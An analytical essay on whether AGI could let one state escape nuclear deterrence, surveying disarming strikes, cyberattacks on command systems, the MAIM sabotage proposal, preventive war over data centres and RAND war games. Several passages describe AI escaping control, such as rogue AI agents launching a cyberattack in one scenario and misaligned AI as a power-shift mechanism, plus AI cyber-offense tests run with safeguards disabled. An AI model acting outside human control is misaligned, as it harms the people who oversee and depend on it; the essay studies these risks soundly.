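Fearon compares a war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

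To escape this, a state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate, stop whatever survived, or do some of both. The table gives the average number of warheads that would reach their targets if the rival had 1,550, the number New START allowed.

| Share destroyed in the first strike | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1,550 | 155 | 16 |
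| **90%** | 155 | 16 | 1.6 |
| **99%** | 16 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Fearon treats the disarming strike and the perfect defence as alternatives, and either would have to be nearly flawless on its own. The combination is more worrying, because two imperfect systems together could bring the number of warheads that arrive close to zero. Even in the last cell, there is about a one in seven chance that at least one warhead arrives, if the warheads' fates are independent.

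### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and missiles on trucks survive a first strike because the attacker does not know where they are. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even the quietest submarines. He also imagines swarms of mouse-sized drones that sneak up on nuclear forces and sabotage them.

For this to work, the sensors would first have to pick up a signal, since analysis cannot recover information they never received. AI would then have to separate that signal from noise and decoys, and track every submarine and launcher at once. Finally, the attacker would have to hit them all before any could fire. If it had to destroy ten submarines, with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten would be about 60 per cent.

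A single breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet at once, making the attacker's odds much better than that. But the attacker could not know this in advance. Fearon's most persuasive point is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success. He also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. This argument is less persuasive because an attacker might manage with an approximate answer.

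The target state can also make its weapons harder to find. It could use more decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's country. It could also put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. Summarising the interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Rodriguez says that AI plausibly helps with targeting, but that physics and countermeasures limit how much.

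Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite, that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. Much of this disagreement is about whether the target would have time to respond. A government can order decoys quickly, but a new class of submarine takes many years. Fearon's countermeasures work if the target sees the danger coming and has those years, which is not the case in Aschenbrenner's scenario. The countermeasures could also be dangerous, since a bomb hidden near a foreign city could cause a crisis if anyone found it.

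### Missile defence without leaks

In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its allies reportedly shot down 99 per cent of them. Aschenbrenner cites this as a sign of what superior technology can do, and expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The same interception rate against 1,550 nuclear warheads would let about 16 through. The Iranian attack was also much easier to stop, because many of the weapons were slow drones and the defenders had warning. Long-range missiles can release decoys alongside their warheads, and newer designs can change course unpredictably. If an attacker chose those course changes at random, even a superintelligence could not predict them.

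A perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices across borders, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia and used them against military airfields. An AI that could detect all such smuggling would defeat these tactics too, but the defender would need two near-perfect systems, neither of which it could fully test.

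### Cyberattack on nuclear command

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. It would have to enter networks not connected to the internet, block every channel that could carry a launch order, and do so everywhere at once without warning. The target could eventually repair the damage, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government in the meantime.

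Fearon proposes isolating these systems more rigorously and using code tables printed on paper. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that even AGI would have no reliable way into an isolated network. That is a little too confident, because Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, got into an isolated plant, probably on a USB drive. However, it attacked one kind of machine at one site, and Iran recovered.

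Some states have planned for the loss of their commanders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack destroys the government, so cutting off London might not prevent retaliation. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the people in charge.

AI has become much better at breaking into ordinary networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute. By December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The newer model's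 fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Real systems are harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 per cent for an earlier model, but none of those rated "Elite".

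These results are good evidence that AI could soon help a state attack companies, power grids and perhaps military supply systems. They are weak evidence about attacks on nuclear command, because no test combined an isolated network, alert defenders and the need to disable everything at once.

Anthropic's cryptography results of November 2026 concern the secrecy of messages. An unreleased Claude model found a new quantum-computer attack on certain problems involving lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) finds that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack matters because scaling up these standards would add less security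 than cryptographers had believed. The group expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that lattice cryptography is not broken, and *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees no present risk. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for a different family of lattice systems, so the same research helped defenders.

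A state that had a powerful quantum computer and kept a much better version of this attack secret might read or forge a rival's messages, which could help it find hidden forces. The attack would not destroy a missile, and it would not break the random codes that officers keep on paper and use only once, because those codes do not depend on lattices.

### New weapons

The hardest route to assess is the invention of weapons nobody has yet imagined. Fearon objects that if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, no defence can ever be adequate and there is nothing left to discuss. He adds that anyone who believed this should want to destroy all such research everywhere rather than win the race, because no government could be trusted with that much power.

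Some of the named examples also look doubtful. Aschenbrenner mentions germs that target particular ethnic groups, but Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make such germs hard to design. Fearon worries more that AI will help terrorists and small groups make biological or chemical weapons. That would endanger every state without giving any one of them an advantage.

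Turning a brilliant design into a weapon that soldiers can use also takes factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces integrate it into what they do. Robots might take over much of the factory work, but they would not resolve disputes over which military service gets funding.

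Weisiger considers the limits of even a perfect military AI. In 1940 Germany deceived the French about where its main attack would come and won a crushing victory. But if the French and British had moved their forces to the Ardennes in time, they could have surrounded the attacking army. A perfect AI might have identified the German plan as the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. Opponents also learn to be unpredictable, and they copy or counter whatever works. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Heavy losses mean that even the better-equipped side must keep replacing its machines, so what its AI can do is limited by how much its factories can produce.

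This argument is strongest between armies of roughly equal quality, and Weisiger accepts that the gap between advanced and backward armies would widen. Fearon allows that a state might win much more easily for a time if it could disable an enemy's sensors and communications while protecting its own. China might use such an advantage to seize Taiwan, for example. That would be a large shift in power, but well short of a decisive advantage. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in land wars once several states had it, because attackers would have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

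### Growth that outruns all rivals

Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year, enough for the leader to far outgrow everyone else within a decade. A RAND simulation of 2025 to 2045 suggests embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster.

The two figures lead to very different outcomes. An economy growing at 5.8 per cent a year would, after ten years, be about 44 per cent larger than a rival that started at the same size and grew at 2 per cent. At 30 per cent a year, it would be about 11 times as large. Both growth rates come from assumptions about a technology that does not yet exist, so neither estimate can rule out the other.

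An early lead could also reinforce itself. In another RAND model, two economies compete over AGI. Better technology leads to wider use, the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology, and the profits pay for more computing hardware.

Wealth alone does not overcome a nuclear deterrent, as North Korea's survival shows, but a much richer state could afford the sensors and interceptors that the other routes require. Economic growth is also the slowest route, which gives rivals time to respond. By Powell's reasoning, a gradual shift is also less likely than a sudden one to cause a war.

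### From capability to power

Jacob Stokes draws a wider map in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington. It names five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misaligned AI or a large-scale loss of control
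- political effects that follow from the other changes.

For any of them to work, AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than other means. In some cases, converting its abilities into power could prove unworkable.

The mechanisms can also weaken a state. A government that lost control of its own AI would gain no advantage from it, and Amadori and colleagues observe that people who believe AI could give a decisive advantage generally assume its builders will keep control. AI propaganda may also be less effective than hoped. Fearon expects it to produce more distrust and division rather than mass conversion, and Weisiger thinks that people who suspect a message comes from an enemy's AI may resist harder.

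Military victory does not guarantee political control. The United States quickly defeated the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

### How long a lead would last

Any lead shrinks if the rival can copy the leader's work. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories had such weak security that China could easily steal their key methods or trained models. A state that stole an AI capable of doing AI research could start its own intelligence explosion, and might move faster if it ignored safety. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

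Copies also spread legally, because companies publish some models as "open-weight", which anyone can download and run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a British government finding that such models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The AI Security Institute warns that this may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. A rival with a copy may also lack the computing power to run it on the same scale.

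A lag of four to seven months would amount to only three to six years of military progress at Aschenbrenner's rate of a century per decade. But AI progress may be speeding up. METR, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference.

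At double the pace, a rival four to seven months behind is missing as much progress as a rival eight to fourteen months behind was at the old pace. So a lead can get shorter in time even as the gap in progress grows. METR's estimate is the best evidence so far for the first step in the dominance argument, that AI speeds up AI research. It does not show that one state is pulling away, because METR studied one company and its rivals may be accelerating too. It is also not direct evidence of whether anyone could find a submarine or stop a missile.

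### Whether faster development would be safer

In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. The early nuclear age was similar, with repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. Faster and more visible progress would shorten that period, whereas most critics of an AI race want it to slow down. Once AGI arrives, it might help leaders predict how an enemy would react to a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises begin with a misreading.

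Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see each other's progress, for example through published test results or the size of computing facilities. Kreps concedes that a state may lose by revealing more than its rival does. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed leads companies and states to cut corners on safety. Speed also leaves less time for the countermeasures Fearon relies on.

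Clearer information about AI could calm governments if Fearon is right, because they would learn that nuclear deterrence still worked. If Aschenbrenner is right, they would learn that they were about to lose that deterrence, and a clear view of a rival's approaching superintelligence could bring war closer, as Britain's clearer view of Hitler did in 1939.

### A real advantage and a believed one

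The obstacles to a decisive advantage over a nuclear power are formidable, and no evidence from 2026 shows that AI has overcome any of them. But preemption pressure depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual pace of progress. Weisiger similarly argues that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Leaders have believed exaggerated claims about military power before, as with the missile gap.

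Leaders may also underrate the danger, or see no reason to act on it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then use it better than they do. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which argues for American restraint, says that a Chinese lead would matter only if it were large enough to undermine American security, and that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States safe.

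A leading state would need to be almost sure that a disarming strike would work, so uncertainty deters it from striking. Its rival needs much less certainty to be afraid. In the earlier example from Patell and Guest's model, a chance of domination above 30 per cent was enough to make the rival attack, though the leading state might consider the same odds far too poor for a first strike.

The leading state's nuclear weapons discourage such an attack, because retaliation could make war as bad for the rival as domination. A frightened rival would then have more reason to choose something less drastic, such as secret sabotage or a faster and less careful AI programme of its own.

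## Proposals to sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects

Secret sabotage might let a frightened state slow its rival with less risk of war than an open attack. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on such sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other could destroy it in return.

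They considered and rejected three other strategies. Leaving AI unregulated would do nothing about terrorists or rival states. A voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. The third strategy was an American race for a monopoly, such as the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024. Satellites could easily spot such a project, and China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

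The argument for MAIM is that states would find a rival's superintelligence intolerable, could see it coming, and could sabotage it. Knowing this, no state would try to build one alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the AI powers, and they want governments to preserve it. They could be right about one claim and wrong about the other, for example if MAIM is likely but dangerous.

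### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible measures on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a model's training so that it performs worse than its builders expected.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
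5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that states should get better at cyberattacks so that they can avoid physical ones. It also recommends that AI powers tell each other in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a larger war. To protect civilians, it proposes putting large data centres far from cities, as missile silos are.

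Secret sabotage is less provocative, but it is also a weaker deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a government whose model was sabotaged might blame bad luck and have no new reason to fear its rival.

Hidden attacks could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, and in Fearon's theory, such a secret can prevent a settlement.

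### Whether a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable

MAIM's first premise covers two dangers. A rival that built and controlled a superintelligence might dominate everyone else. If the rival lost control of it, the AI could threaten every country, including the rival's own. So even if China trusted American intentions, it would have a reason to stop an American project if it doubted that the Americans could control the AI.

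Nuclear weapons might still protect a state whose rival had superintelligence. Oscar Delaney, who collected the main objections and replies for IAPS, adds that the United States might not find it worthwhile to dominate China even if it could. In a confrontation, it would lose trade and divert resources from its own growth, and any surviving Chinese missiles would put American cities at risk. But Chinese leaders could hardly rely on American restraint. The United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that it thought threatened its core interests, and little could make it keep a promise once it had a decisive advantage.

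Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's position as a great power. Chinese experts do not seem to expect this yet. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Michael Mazarr of RAND says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports agree that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

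### Knowing when to act

The second premise is that states can see a rival's breakthrough coming. Large data centres are hard to conceal, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*, and China has capable spies. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion would probably take months or years, which would give China time to notice it. China might miss a much faster one, and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

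But seeing a data centre does not reveal what the AI inside can do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because a government could keep adding computing power in steps each too small to provoke a response.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, made this a central point of their 2025 critique of MAIM. They expected each side to watch the other with near paranoia. They wrote, in a passage Mazarr quotes, that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

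Defenders of MAIM reply that a threat can deter without a clear red line. NATO countries haven't specified exactly what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia would probably send more jets if it were sure that nobody would respond. A state could also show its limits by starting with mild sabotage and escalating gradually.

The comparison with jets is only partly convincing. A Russian pilot doesn't know how NATO will respond, but both sides can see where the jet is. With AI, a state might not know whether a breakthrough had happened or how its rival would respond to it.

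Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this uncertainty through inspections, which states could use the threat of sabotage to demand. An AI inspector might examine a facility's code and report only whether it was training a forbidden model, avoiding the risk that a human inspector would leak secrets learned on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative. If it worked, it would also protect ordinary data centres, because a rival could tell them apart from the projects it feared.

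### Whether sabotage would work

The third premise, that sabotage is feasible, rests on how vulnerable data centres are. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would make later expansion very hard. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

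The war with Iran showed that data centres are physically fragile. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. But those sites were in small countries near Iran, and the strikes came during an open war. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

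A government under attack could also spread its training across many sites, adding to the hundreds of targets that Mazarr and his colleagues already thought out of reach without nuclear weapons. The reply is that AI computing is still concentrated in a small number of places, and that dispersing or burying it would take long enough for a rival to catch up. Even a false claim of sabotage might be effective. If China claimed to have hidden a flaw in an American model, the United States might not dare use that model in its armed forces.

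The concentration of data centres makes them easy targets, but it could also make an attack on them more dangerous. The Modern War Institute thinks much of a country's economy could come to depend on a few dozen huge sites. If that happened, the country would probably treat an attack on them as an attack on its whole economy, so a rival that wanted only to stop one training run might start a much larger war.

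Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. He gives China a 60 per cent chance of achieving this if it already expected to lose its place as a great power. Six months could give China enough time to negotiate or catch up, but the delay would not end the American programme. China might have to attack again, this time against better-hidden targets.

### Whether the threat would deter

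Even if sabotage worked, the threat of it might not stop a determined state. Washington might think China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" and then done little. China might also hesitate to carry out the threat because the United States could retaliate and has nuclear weapons. In April 2025 Delaney and Peter Wildeford published an essay titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The same month David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, published a critique setting out changes that MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

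Delaney nonetheless puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent, arguing that most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. China could make backing down easier by accepting limits on its own AI, and the American government might then present the slowdown as a safety measure rather than a surrender. But hawks could still prevail, particularly if voters saw concessions to China as weakness.

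Multiplying the three estimates gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would describe events correctly. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. The estimates also imply a 17 per cent chance that China does serious damage to American AI and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney does not say how often that would end in war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that MAIM could lead to a dangerous confrontation almost as easily as to a stable standoff.

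Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, neither side could win by attacking first, because the other could always retaliate, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to attack first. It also rewards a state for hiding its work and finishing quickly, because a state that already had superintelligence might be able to block an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that MAIM would add to nuclear deterrence, not replace it, which would give both sides a reason to keep sabotage limited. But this reply complicates the first premise, because China has less to fear from American superintelligence if nuclear weapons still protect it. If superintelligence would end that protection, China must act while its weapons still work, and it may not know how long that will be.

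Even a working standoff might not last. Delaney thinks its survival would depend on verification, because a state that suspected its rival of cheating would want to cheat first. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend it to last for decades. They expect states that want the benefits of better AI to accept more inspection in return for less risk of sabotage.

### Would anyone go to war over AI?

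Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, and they worry more about a leader protecting its monopoly than about a laggard. They reached this view by assessing three scenarios using factors that affect the risk of preventive war.

This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on a credible threat from the state that is behind. That state would have to attack based on a forecast, before anyone knew what AGI could do. A state that already had AGI would know more about its value and might expect it to weaken any retaliation. Still, a monopoly does not make an attack inevitable. When the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, it did not attack the Soviet Union.

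In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not stop the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop an activity that looks harmless.

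They also worry that a government might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 rather than let the Soviet Union keep missiles in Cuba.

An intelligence explosion might be difficult to see plainly. President Kennedy had aerial photographs of the missiles that he could show to the world, but a government that suspected a rival's intelligence explosion might have only intercepted messages, reports from spies and disputed test results. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over air strikes and then made a deal, so the crisis is better evidence of a willingness to run risks than of a willingness to attack.

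States may be more likely to attack a rival's AI projects during a war that began for another reason. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney expects that an attack on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish once China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan. Past attacks on nuclear programmes support this, since most also took place during wars already under way.

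### Why a race might defeat itself

Racing for superintelligence could make a state less safe if it leads rivals to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing also gives the rival grounds to attack. They reason from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

An American race would then avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. China might not realise how important superintelligence was, in which case there would be no Chinese race to fear. The United States might keep its project secret, though a project that large would leave many traces. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then be so close that nobody could risk slowing down for safety.

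Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal American models. Moving the work into one closely guarded place would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike. But if China could steal the models, it could keep up, and the expensive race would bring the United States no decisive lead.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even without a war. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one state a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And the few people who controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own government. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

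They conclude that both countries would prefer joint restraint if each could trust the other. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, this threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

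Another of their examples shows why a cautious government might still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they would choose to build. A reliable agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

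The argument is strongest against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that thinks this is possible but unlikely could race as a precaution, while an equally uncertain rival decides that an attack is not worth the risk. This avoids war for now, but the situation could change quickly if new evidence convinced the rival that superintelligence would be decisive.

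Katzke and Futerman are also probably too optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. But in 2026 the leading developers are companies that sell their models to the public, and they can use similar chips to train a new model or serve customers.

### A planning exercise and its headlines

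Jacob Stokes's CNAS report, published on 27 August 2026, considers how the United States should respond if China were about to win the race to AGI. It recommends that Washington rehearse such a crisis to work out when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends better tracking of progress towards AGI, and talks with China about it. The published summary does not mention military strikes. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the recommendations are Stokes's own.

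Stokes discussed strikes as one of several options. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French technology site Developpez, quotes him as calling them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his suggestion that cyberattacks, a milder measure, "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

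At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, according to a South China Morning Post account reproduced on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. Some of the strikes under discussion would come before China had AGI, which would make them preventive rather than preemptive. Stokes was asking the government to prepare for a decision, not urging it to attack. But such preparations can make an attack easier to order later, and China might not believe that they were only a precaution.

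Many news reports presented the option as a recommendation. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed the words of its title to the former official. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a headline on a Chinese news portal, calls the idea extremely reckless and says that an American think tank "proposed" military strikes. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the same claim and carries a notice that it does not represent official OECD views.

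Chinese intelligence officers can read the original report, so the headlines may have misled the public more than the Chinese government. But even an accurate account could alarm Beijing, because it describes a former White House official asking American agencies to prepare for possible attacks on Chinese territory. A government cannot distance itself from a private researcher, whose views it never endorsed, as easily as the Truman administration could disown a navy secretary who called for preventive war in 1950.

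William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future, since a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. Stokes also acknowledged the risk of a general war, but the two differ on whether planning for such an attack is prudent or makes it more likely.

### Protecting AI instead of threatening it

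In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He accepts that promises alone would not create trust, so he would support them with better intelligence about rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and protection against attacks and accidents. He calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

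| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat to attack a rival's AI** | Keep it credible | Renounce it |
| **Data centres** | Build them in remote places and do not fortify them | Disperse, conceal and defend them |
| **Knowledge of the rival** | Espionage, and inspections backed by the threat of sabotage | Espionage and confidence-building measures |
| **What keeps the peace** | Each side can stop the other's project | Each side can withstand an attack and retaliate |

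The proposal relies on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make new products, so no country would gain complete control in a single moment. He instead expects a series of smaller dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to design a disease or an AI system causing harm on its own. An attack on China would do little to prevent these.

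The plan would offer less protection if progress were sudden. Mazarr concedes that a single clear threshold could make leaders fear defeat and act rashly. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which makes a sudden change somewhat easier to imagine, although faster progress could still come in small steps.

A second RAND proposal is meant not to depend on any forecast of how AGI will arrive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to absorb it and still be able to respond. A government confident that it could do this would have less reason to strike at the first sign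 of danger.

Surviving an attack by an enemy's AI may be harder than surviving a missile attack. Cold War planners knew roughly what a nuclear warhead would do and could design submarines and shelters accordingly. Frelinger and Mueller want defences against weapons that are changing quickly and may not exist yet. Their approach should work well against better cyberattacks or drones, but nobody can promise it would work against a superintelligence.

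Protecting data centres could also frighten a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to the missile defences that the ABM Treaty restricted, because a state that no longer feared sabotage could make a bid for dominance. Mazarr compares resilience to the secure nuclear forces that made retaliation certain. The first comparison fits a data centre that trains a superintelligence, and the second fits one that runs a country's power grid or air defences. A rival may not know from the outside how a protected data centre is being used.

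The choice also affects ordinary security policy. Delaney points out that someone who wants MAIM to work should stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them without missiles. Someone who wants the United States to race should favor the strongest cybersecurity. But weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal dangerous models, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to prevent. Better verification and research on keeping AI under human control would be useful under either policy.

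Another form of assurance would build restraint into the AI itself. Delaney suggests that the United States could make rules that forbid its models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a new AI without that safeguard. If the AI followed these rules, they might bind a future president better than a treaty would. But China would need a way to confirm that the AI followed them, and American leaders might not want to give up an option they could never recover.

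## War games, survey experiments and simulations with language models

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so researchers have invented such crises and recorded what officials, members of the public and language models choose in them.

### Officials and experts in invented crises

RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise is a fairly direct test of preemption pressure over AI. Players advise the American president after intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise.

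The players' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also often recommended relaxing energy regulations to help the AI companies.

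This fits the theory that belief in a decisive advantage encourages haste and risk-taking. But RAND did not assign beliefs at random, so some players who already favoured a hard line on China may have adopted the view of AGI that justified it.

In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the AI race, teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The companies tend to race each other, and often promise governments safety while neglecting it internally. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the game, based on 43 games over four years. They did not set out to measure how often a lagging government attacks.

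Uncertainty about who is responsible for an attack can slow players down. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of a RAND exercise that begins with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the scenario, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Players favoured incompatible responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI, so they wanted to identify the attacker quickly before choosing. A report on other cyber war games, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind the attack.

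Unlike the players in these cyber games, Schelling's nervous governments act on weaker evidence as their fear grows, probably because they expect to lose their forces if they wait. A player who fears that a rival's superintelligence will soon make resistance impossible is in a similar position, and may also be less patient than the cyber players.

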